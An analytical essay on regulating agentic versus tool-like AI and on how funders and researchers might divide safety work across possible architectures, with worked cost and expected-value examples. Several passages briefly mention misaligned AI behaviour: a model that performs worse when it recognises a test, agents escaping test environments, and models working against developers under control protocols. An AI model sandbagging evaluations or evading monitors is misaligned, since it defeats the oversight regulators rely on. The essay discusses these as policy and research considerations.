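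Aguirre's accounting does contain one small advantage for tools. It counts all the computation that led to an output, including earlier outputs that the system fed back to itself, but the count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Suppose that training used 4 × 10²⁶ operations. An agent running by itself at the maximum speed would use up the rest of the allowance in

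(10²⁷ − 4 × 10²⁶) ÷ 10²⁰ = 6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 69 days

A system that people regularly redirect might never reach the limit. The advantage disappears for smaller systems, since an agent running at a hundredth of that speed could continue for about 19 years.

| What the law regulates | What the inspector looks at | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the software allows | The list of tools and permissions | Customers add their own scaffold |
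| Autonomy after modification | Results on many-step tasks | Better scaffolds appear after the test |
| Generality | Performance on tasks outside the stated purpose | Several narrow systems joined together |
| Training method | Training code and records | Disputes over what counts as a whole task |
| Computing power | Chips and operations used | More efficient training |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for those capabilities | A model that does worse when it recognises a test |

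### Countries that don't sign

A rule about architecture is hard to verify abroad. A foreign government can't see whether a data centre is training a passive model or an agent, because the chips and buildings look the same. It has a much better chance of estimating how many chips the data centre holds. This is probably why proposals that account for rivals mostly rely on hardware, even when they are mainly meant to limit autonomy.

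Aguirre wants the US, China and any other country that can make advanced chips to negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Countries that joined would get technical help, and those that did not would face export controls on high-end hardware. He thinks verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms, because few companies make the chips. The chips could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips or stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. He concedes that the limits will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

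Sanders and Casar's summary proposes export controls too, along with international agreements. Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed protective legislation. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post about the bill, it would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. This would give foreign governments a reason to pass such laws, but not necessarily to enforce them.

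According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the two main policies towards China are to slow its AI development from outside and to make a deal. Export controls can slow a country down without its consent, but they can't make it build tools rather than agents with the chips it already has. China would have to agree to that, and would presumably want to inspect American developers in return. A treaty about architecture might therefore require companies on both sides to open their training records to a rival country, which seems much harder to negotiate than a count of chips.

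Such a treaty could also backfire if it promotes tools but fails to prevent agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning agents while promoting tools, and raises the concern that people will build agents anyway. A newly built agent could then use the tools, and would immediately benefit from years of progress in forecasting and planning. The post suggests that it might be better to get agents earlier, while tools are still weak. This argument depends on agents being nearly impossible to prevent. If a ban delayed them by ten years, the extra time could outweigh the harm from a more sudden jump in capability, particularly if researchers used the tools to work on safety. But the concern is a reason to oppose a ban that only the most careful countries obey.

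### What nuclear regulators learned about prescribing designs

American nuclear regulators have faced a similar choice between prescribing a design and prescribing a result. Nearly all US power reactors are cooled with ordinary water, and many of the older rules were written with that in mind. One rule, for example, limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F during a loss of coolant. The limit makes sense for zirconium alloy tubes in water, because the metal reacts with steam at high temperatures. It is of little use for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt coolant, since that reactor has no fuel tubes.

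Developers of such reactors had to ask for exemptions or show that some rule did not apply to them. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to establish a "technology-inclusive" licensing framework by the end of 2027. The Commission's framework, Part 53, puts more weight on results, such as the radiation dose a person at the edge of the site could receive in an accident. The designer of any type of reactor can try to show that the design meets the limit.

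Like the rule about fuel tubes, a law requiring AI developers to use bounded model calls and readable plans would be easy to check and would work for the systems lawmakers had in mind. If it had passed in early 2023, it would have started to look outdated within two years, because by then models had learned to divide up problems by themselves. Congress gave the Commission almost nine years to produce a framework for reactors, which change far more slowly than AI systems do. A requirement about the whole system's behaviour would have lasted longer, for the same reasons that safety claims do.

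The comparison also shows that regulators need a reliable way to predict results before they can regulate them. Reactor engineers can calculate how heat and radiation spread, and they have decades of operating records. An AI model, unlike a fuel tube, might behave differently when it is being inspected. Nobody can yet calculate, with nearly the confidence a dose limit requires, how likely a trained agent is to escape its test environment. Aguirre asks for a numerical guarantee with a reason to believe it, and hopes that mathematical proofs about programs will eventually provide one. So far, people can prove only simple properties of fairly short programs.

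Demanding that kind of evidence from every developer today might in effect ban all advanced AI, including tools, but accepting weaker evidence could let an unsafe agent pass. A compromise is to regulate the result and let certain designs count as partial evidence. The developer of a system that can't act without human approval would have less to prove, while the developer of an autonomous agent would have to make the full case. Aguirre's safe harbours work roughly like this. Unlike a list of permitted designs, they also leave room for an architecture that nobody has thought of.

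### The law as it stands

No law in force appears to require developers to build general-purpose AI with a particular architecture. ControlAI's *How to Help* says that most countries have no regulation aimed at superintelligence. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. Providers of those models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but may choose any architecture. California's law on frontier AI also uses a computing threshold, and requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

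Another part of the EU Act comes closest to a design requirement. It says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as ones used in hiring. That duty doesn't apply yet. When it does, a provider could probably meet it with a trained agent that has a good interface and a stop button.

### When breaking the rule pays

If the EU added a rule requiring tool-like AI and enforced it with its existing fines for providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine would be 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest developers could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover. Companies with a turnover below €500 million could be fined a larger share, such as 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

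Let *c* be the yearly profit that a company gives up by selling a tool instead of an agent, as a share of its turnover, and let *p* be the probability of a fine. If the fine is the only consequence, breaking the rule pays when

*c* > *p* × 3%

If the competitiveness gap costs a company more than 3% of turnover, paying the fine is cheaper than complying, even when the fine is certain. With a 50% chance of a fine, the threshold is 1.5%. Slow enforcement also lowers it, because a company that sells an illegal agent for three years before receiving a single fine needs to gain only 1% of turnover a year to cover it. Customers who prefer systems they can understand would reduce *c*, but only a strong preference would bring a large gap below these thresholds.

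The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. Losing a market can cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover. For example, a hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion would lose €800 million a year by switching to tool-like AI. If it makes 20% of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that revenue as profit, a year's exclusion would cost it €1 billion, which is more than it would lose by switching.

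The company might also have to pay for harm. Assume that an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €20 billion of damage for which the company is liable, compared with 0.5% for a tool. The agent then adds 1.5% × €20 billion = €300 million to expected costs. Injured people can sue whether or not the Commission acts, so this amount doesn't depend on *p*.

| | Enforcement certain | 25% chance of enforcement |
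|---|---|---|
| Fine | €300 million | €75 million |
| One year outside the EU market | €1,000 million | €250 million |
| Extra liability | €300 million | €300 million |
| Expected cost of breaking the rule | €1,600 million | €625 million |
| Cost of obeying it | €800 million | €800 million |

With certain enforcement, the fine alone would not have deterred the company, but the three costs together clearly do. At 25% they don't. The company breaks even when

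*p* = (800 − 300) ÷ (300 + 1,000) ≈ 38%

Liability may deter less than the table suggests, because a company can't pay more than it has. If paying €10 billion would bankrupt it, the extra liability amounts to only €150 million for its owners, and the break-even probability rises to 50%. Holding executives personally liable, as Aguirre proposes, is partly a way to close this gap.

The calculation so far assumes that the company sells the same product everywhere. It could instead sell a tool in Europe and an agent elsewhere. If the cost of obeying is proportional to sales, it falls from €800 million to €160 million, while the fine still depends on worldwide turnover and stays at €300 million. A fine with a probability of just over 53% would then be enough without exclusion or lawsuits. So a large market can probably keep agents out more easily than the 3% figure implies, although the company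 would still train and sell them in other markets.

Sanders and Casar chose penalties that don't scale with turnover. People who break or evade their ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". Few executives would risk that over a gap of a few percent. But prosecutors and juries may hesitate to impose such a sentence on someone for training a model that another person could "easily" have modified, and if conviction is unlikely, *p* matters again despite the severe penalty. Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited development to be "as crisp as possible", which is easier for a number of operations than for the difference between a tool and an agent.

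## Dividing research effort between architectures

If the law doesn't settle which architecture wins, researchers and funders have to choose projects while the answer is still uncertain. One way to choose is:

1. List the architectures that could plausibly do most of the important work by the time the results are ready, including mixed designs. Give each one a probability.
2. Estimate how valuable each project would be under each architecture. The substitution test shows how much of its safety argument would survive.
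3. Estimate the cost of switching to another project, in months of work and lost staff.
4. Estimate how far the project would itself change which architecture wins.
5. Compare the expected values, then vary the probabilities until the choice changes.

Nobody knows the probabilities well, so the last step is the most useful. If the same project is the best choice at every probability from 10% to 30%, researchers don't need to settle whether the right figure is 15% or 25%.

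### A worked example

Suppose that either composed systems or trained agents will dominate, and a funder is comparing three projects. The values are invented.

| Project | Value if composed systems dominate | Value if trained agents dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Better supervision of separate components | 10 | 1 |
| Better reward checks for trained agents | 1 | 10 |
| A test of a system property, such as monitorability | 7 | 7 |

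If *p* is the probability that composed systems dominate, the expected values are:

- components: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*
- reward checks: 1*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 9*p*
- system property: 7

The system-property project, valued at 7, is the best choice only when *p* is between one third and two thirds. Above that range the component project is worth more, and below it the reward project is. If the system-property project is valued at 6, the range shrinks to between 44% and 56%, and at 5.5 it disappears. Someone who likes system properties could easily write down 7 where a sceptic would write 6, so this value deserves as much scrutiny as *p*.

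A funder who puts *p* at 20% should prefer the reward project, which is worth 8.2. The system-property project is worth 1.2 points less, but it protects against a bad forecast. If *p* is really 50%, the reward project is worth only 5.5.

The system-property project may also be less general than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading models will reason mostly in hidden numbers rather than readable text, and that a monitorability test would be worth only 2 in that case. The project's expected value then falls from 7 to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6, which removes most of its advantage.

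### Reasons to spread the effort

The calculation so far favours putting all effort into the highest-scoring project. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for spreading research across different assumptions so that some of it would probably prove relevant. One dimension along which she compared assumptions was modularity, ranging from end-to-end systems to systems made of many separately trained parts. She wanted more people to work on the modular end, which she said Drexler had mostly explored alone.

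Advocates of a research portfolio often compare it to investing. One critic pointed out that investors diversify because they will give up some expected return for steadier returns, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should want the largest expected reduction in risk. On this view, a portfolio needs a different justification, such as diminishing returns or the value of learning about several approaches. The critic still thought a portfolio was probably right, but noted that returns may increase at first, since research is very hard for someone working alone in a field. If safety work helps only once it is mature, it might even be best to concentrate on the most likely path to advanced AI.

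Diminishing returns can be added to the example by assuming that a project's value grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money produces twice the value. The best budget shares are then proportional to the squares of the expected values:

| Probability that composed systems dominate | Components | Reward checks | System property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 64.1% | 34.4% |
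| 20% | 6.3% | 54.2% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 44.7% |

The system-property project now gets at least a third of the money in every row, including the two where it would lose a direct comparison. But a square root overstates how productive the first few hours on any project are. In a group of five, 6.3% is about a third of one person's time, which is probably too little to achieve anything. Small groups should therefore usually specialise, and funders should be responsible for the mix.

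Another reason to keep some work going on the less likely architecture is that a group may later need to switch to it. Suppose a project lasts two years, each year provides half its value, and the winner becomes clear after the first year. A group that puts *p* at 20% starts with reward checks. If composed systems win, the group has to switch, and it loses 4 points in doing so if nobody in the group knows the subject, but only 1 point if a small team has spent 10% of the group's first-year effort on components.

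- Without the small team: 4.1 + 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 8.3
- With the small team: 3.83 + 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 8.63

The small team is worth having as long as *p* is above about 12%. In practice the evidence would arrive gradually, and the group would need warning signs with thresholds to decide when to switch.

Spreading money across topics doesn't necessarily spread it across architectures. Ten projects on deception, hacking and flattery might all rely on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and they would all lose value if a new architecture made that reasoning unreadable.

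### Should research be general or specific?

In 2023 Cotton-Barratt argued that too much of the field's work treated advanced AI as a black box and planned around it. He wanted people to study particular kinds of AI and where they were heading. He listed eight risks, from early agents escaping control to a single actor gaining too much power, and would not put the chance of existential catastrophe from any of them below 1%. Because these risks need different remedies, a plan for "advanced AI" in general would probably not suit any of them very well.

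His own analysis shows the value and the danger of being specific. He came to prefer agency through scaffolding by looking closely at language models, and nobody could have reached that view by treating them as black boxes. But developers largely didn't follow his advice. He had allowed for part of this problem by including misaligned successors to language models among his eight risks. He also warned that transparency by construction might be peculiar to language models, and suggested continuing traditional alignment research in case something replaced them.

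Research that applies across architectures can also examine the inner workings of a particular system. For example, a monitorability test examines one model's reasoning but also works on agents built in other ways. Krakovna made the related point that tests on current systems can teach researchers something general even if future systems are different. Cotton-Barratt's criticism is much stronger against plans that never examine a real system than against tests of system properties.

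### Where researchers work now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each of about 70 agendas. The staff numbers below are Arb's, and the last column is an interpretation of the review's descriptions.

| Agenda | Full-time staff | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, which adjusts models according to their outputs | Over 500 | Language models leading to general AI fairly smoothly |
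| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | Access to networks that current tools can analyse |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | Reasoning that people or other models can read |
| Control, which tries to get useful work from a model that may be working against its developers | 5–50 | Limits and monitors that the model can't defeat |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | Demand for AI without goals of its own |
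| High-Actuation Spaces | 1–10 | Very little about hardware or network design |

High-Actuation Spaces is an explicit hedge against a change in architecture. Its researchers worry that interpretability tools depend on today's kind of computation and won't transfer if later AI runs on something quite different, such as brain-like hardware. They are trying to describe a system's goals independently of what the system runs on, and hope to use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to guarantee that the description is valid.

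*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a similar picture from a list of organisations. It estimates that the technical field had about 600 full-time staff in September 2025, twice the 2022 estimate. By category, the active organisations have 122 people in interpretability, 82 in language model safety and 8 in agent foundations, the abstract study of what agents are and how they reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known group in agent foundations, is listed as having ended its technical work in 2024.

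Cotton-Barratt's complaint therefore no longer fits technical research very well, though it also applied to strategy and policy, which these figures don't cover. Most technical researchers now study the kind of AI that companies are building, and very few are preparing for a different kind.

Both sets of numbers are rough. Arb's team spent about two hours on each entry and says it isn't expert in most of them. Someone from a listed organisation reported that the titles of all three of its papers were wrong, apparently invented by a language model, although the links were correct. Arb has since corrected the titles. The growth analysis lists Apart Research twice and assigns each organisation to a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers. One critic said the analysis measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety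 groups, and so misses many academics.

The two sources also disagree about the size of the field. Arb counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, while the growth analysis finds only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Arb probably includes many company employees who train models to behave well as part of making a product. A funder should decide whether to count them before concluding that another agenda is neglected.

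A small number of people doesn't prove neglect either. In the square-root example, a 5% chance of composed systems dominating would justify 1.5% of the budget, or about nine people in a field of 620. The growth analysis lists ten people at Conjecture. A 20% chance would justify about 39. Whether composed systems are neglected therefore depends mostly on the forecast, but also on the example's invented values.

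Funders can change the split between architectures by influencing what new researchers work on, without moving existing ones. According to the growth analysis, the number of technical staff grows by about 21% a year. Suppose 20% of 600 researchers work on less likely architectures and funders want 40%. Reaching that share would take about a year and a half if every newcomer worked on those architectures, but almost six years if only half did. Funders therefore need to start well before they are sure they want the change.

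### What a small group should attempt

Conjecture's announcement of Cognitive Emulation started an argument about how small organisations can be useful. One commenter said the announcement "massively" reduced their expectations of the company. They thought a small group contributes by making components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research. They considered Cognitive Emulation disconnected from everyone else's work and expected it to have almost no effect unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

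A reply defended the proposal for the same reason, arguing that since nobody knows how to solve alignment, an idea that is "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches" deserves credit. Most researchers avoid projects that will probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal, so good projects of this kind stay neglected.

Both commenters could accept the same formula:

expected value = probability of success × value of success

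A component with a 50% chance of adoption and a value of 20 if adopted has an expected value of 10, the same as a new design with a 1% chance and a value of 1,000. The disagreement is about whether the chance of adoption for Conjecture's design was closer to 1% or to 0.01%. At 0.01%, its expected value would be 0.1. An unusual design is more likely to offer easy gains that nobody else has taken, but being unusual doesn't raise its chance of adoption.

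Another commenter said Conjecture had started too late to build a competitive system from scratch, and would have been more promising seven years earlier. Someone replied that the second project to sequence the human genome started almost seven years after the first, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. But the amount of genome to sequence was fixed, whereas Conjecture had to overtake developers whose systems kept improving.

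The first commenter's advice looks better in hindsight, especially for a group worried about architecture changes. Interpretability tools built for Transformers largely worked on recurrent networks, and others can reuse a tool even if its makers close down. Arb said it knew of no public technical safety output from Conjecture's agenda, now called Cognitive Software, in the year to November 2025, although the company was still active. Unusual bets can still make sense for a small group if it publishes enough for others to use the parts that work.

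Researchers themselves can often switch more easily than organisations. Arb names Roger, for example, among Anthropic's safety researchers, and Lanham worked there too.

### Agendas that try to change which design wins

Conjecture could object that all these calculations treat *p* as something to predict, when Conjecture was trying to change it. Its *Cognitive Emulation* page presents the approach as an alternative to a 'risky "default" path' of very general models with agents built on top, and proposes to start by automating ordinary business workflows. The plan exists because most developers are doing something else, so it makes little sense to criticise it only for that reason.

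The procedure can take this into account by adding a term:

total value = direct value + change in *p* × extra value of a world where composed systems dominate

Suppose that the extra value is 100 on the same scale, and that the component project would raise *p* by one percentage point, which adds 1 to the project's value. If *p* is 60%, the total rises from 6.4 to 7.4, so the component project beats the system-property project. But if *p* is 20%, its direct value is only 2.8, and it would have to raise *p* by 5.4 points to match the reward project. The case for trying to change the outcome is therefore strongest when the outcome is close, or when the safer design would make a very large difference.

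5.4 points is a lot for a company of about ten people. It would need to multiply its influence, perhaps by showing that a composed system does some profitable job better, or by convincing a regulator or a large customer to require one. The effect could also be negative if competitors copy the components and drop the safeguards. The reward project needs the same adjustment, because better reward checks make trained agents more attractive and may lower *p*.

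The defence can also become an excuse, because if composed systems lose ground, their supporters can always say that the systems would have lost more without the agenda. A funder can guard against this by asking at the start how large a change the group expects, by when and through whom. Adoption is easier to check than *p*, so the group might predict, for instance, that three outside companies will use its components within two years, with the limits still in place.

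### A one-page project record

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier review in the series that Arb now runs, complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", because people didn't know what others had abandoned or why. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, and admitted that this was hard. The 2025 edition doesn't collect funding figures at all. Researchers could fill part of this gap themselves by keeping a one-page record for each project. Here is one for an invented project to improve the screening step of a medical literature review:

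| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise | People judge each screening decision separately, and nobody trains the screening model on ratings of the finished report. |
| Warning sign | Two of the five most-used review tools switch to agents trained on finished reports. The project manager checks this. |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, then every six months, or within a month of the warning sign |
| Response | Stop adding features and repeat the substitution test. Move to the salvage plan if the premise fails. |
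| What can be salvaged | 4,000 expert judgements of bias in trials, which can test whether a trained agent screens studies properly |
| What would be lost | The prompts and the code that joins the steps |
| Cost of switching | Two engineers for three months |

The premise should be specific enough for someone outside the project to check. A premise as vague as "AI systems remain interpretable" would let the project continue almost indefinitely. The project needs the review date because a warning sign can fail to appear even when the architecture is changing, and because findings go out of date even if the architecture stays the same.

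Planning to salvage a project's results can change which project is best. In the worked example, each specialised project was worth 1 under the wrong architecture. If reusable data and tests raise that to 4, the component project is worth 4 + 6*p* and the reward project 10 − 6*p*. The better of the two is worth at least 7 whatever *p* is, so the system-property project is never better than both. A funder may therefore get as much protection from requiring reusable results as from paying for a separate general project.

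That works only if the results are reusable. In the first year, the team in the example could give 50 of its expert judgements to someone who works on trained agents and ask that person to build a small test with them. If that fails, perhaps because the judgements refer to steps that a trained agent doesn't have, the team can still change how it records the other 3,950. The team also needs the experts' permission to share the data, which is much easier to get while the experts are still working on the project.
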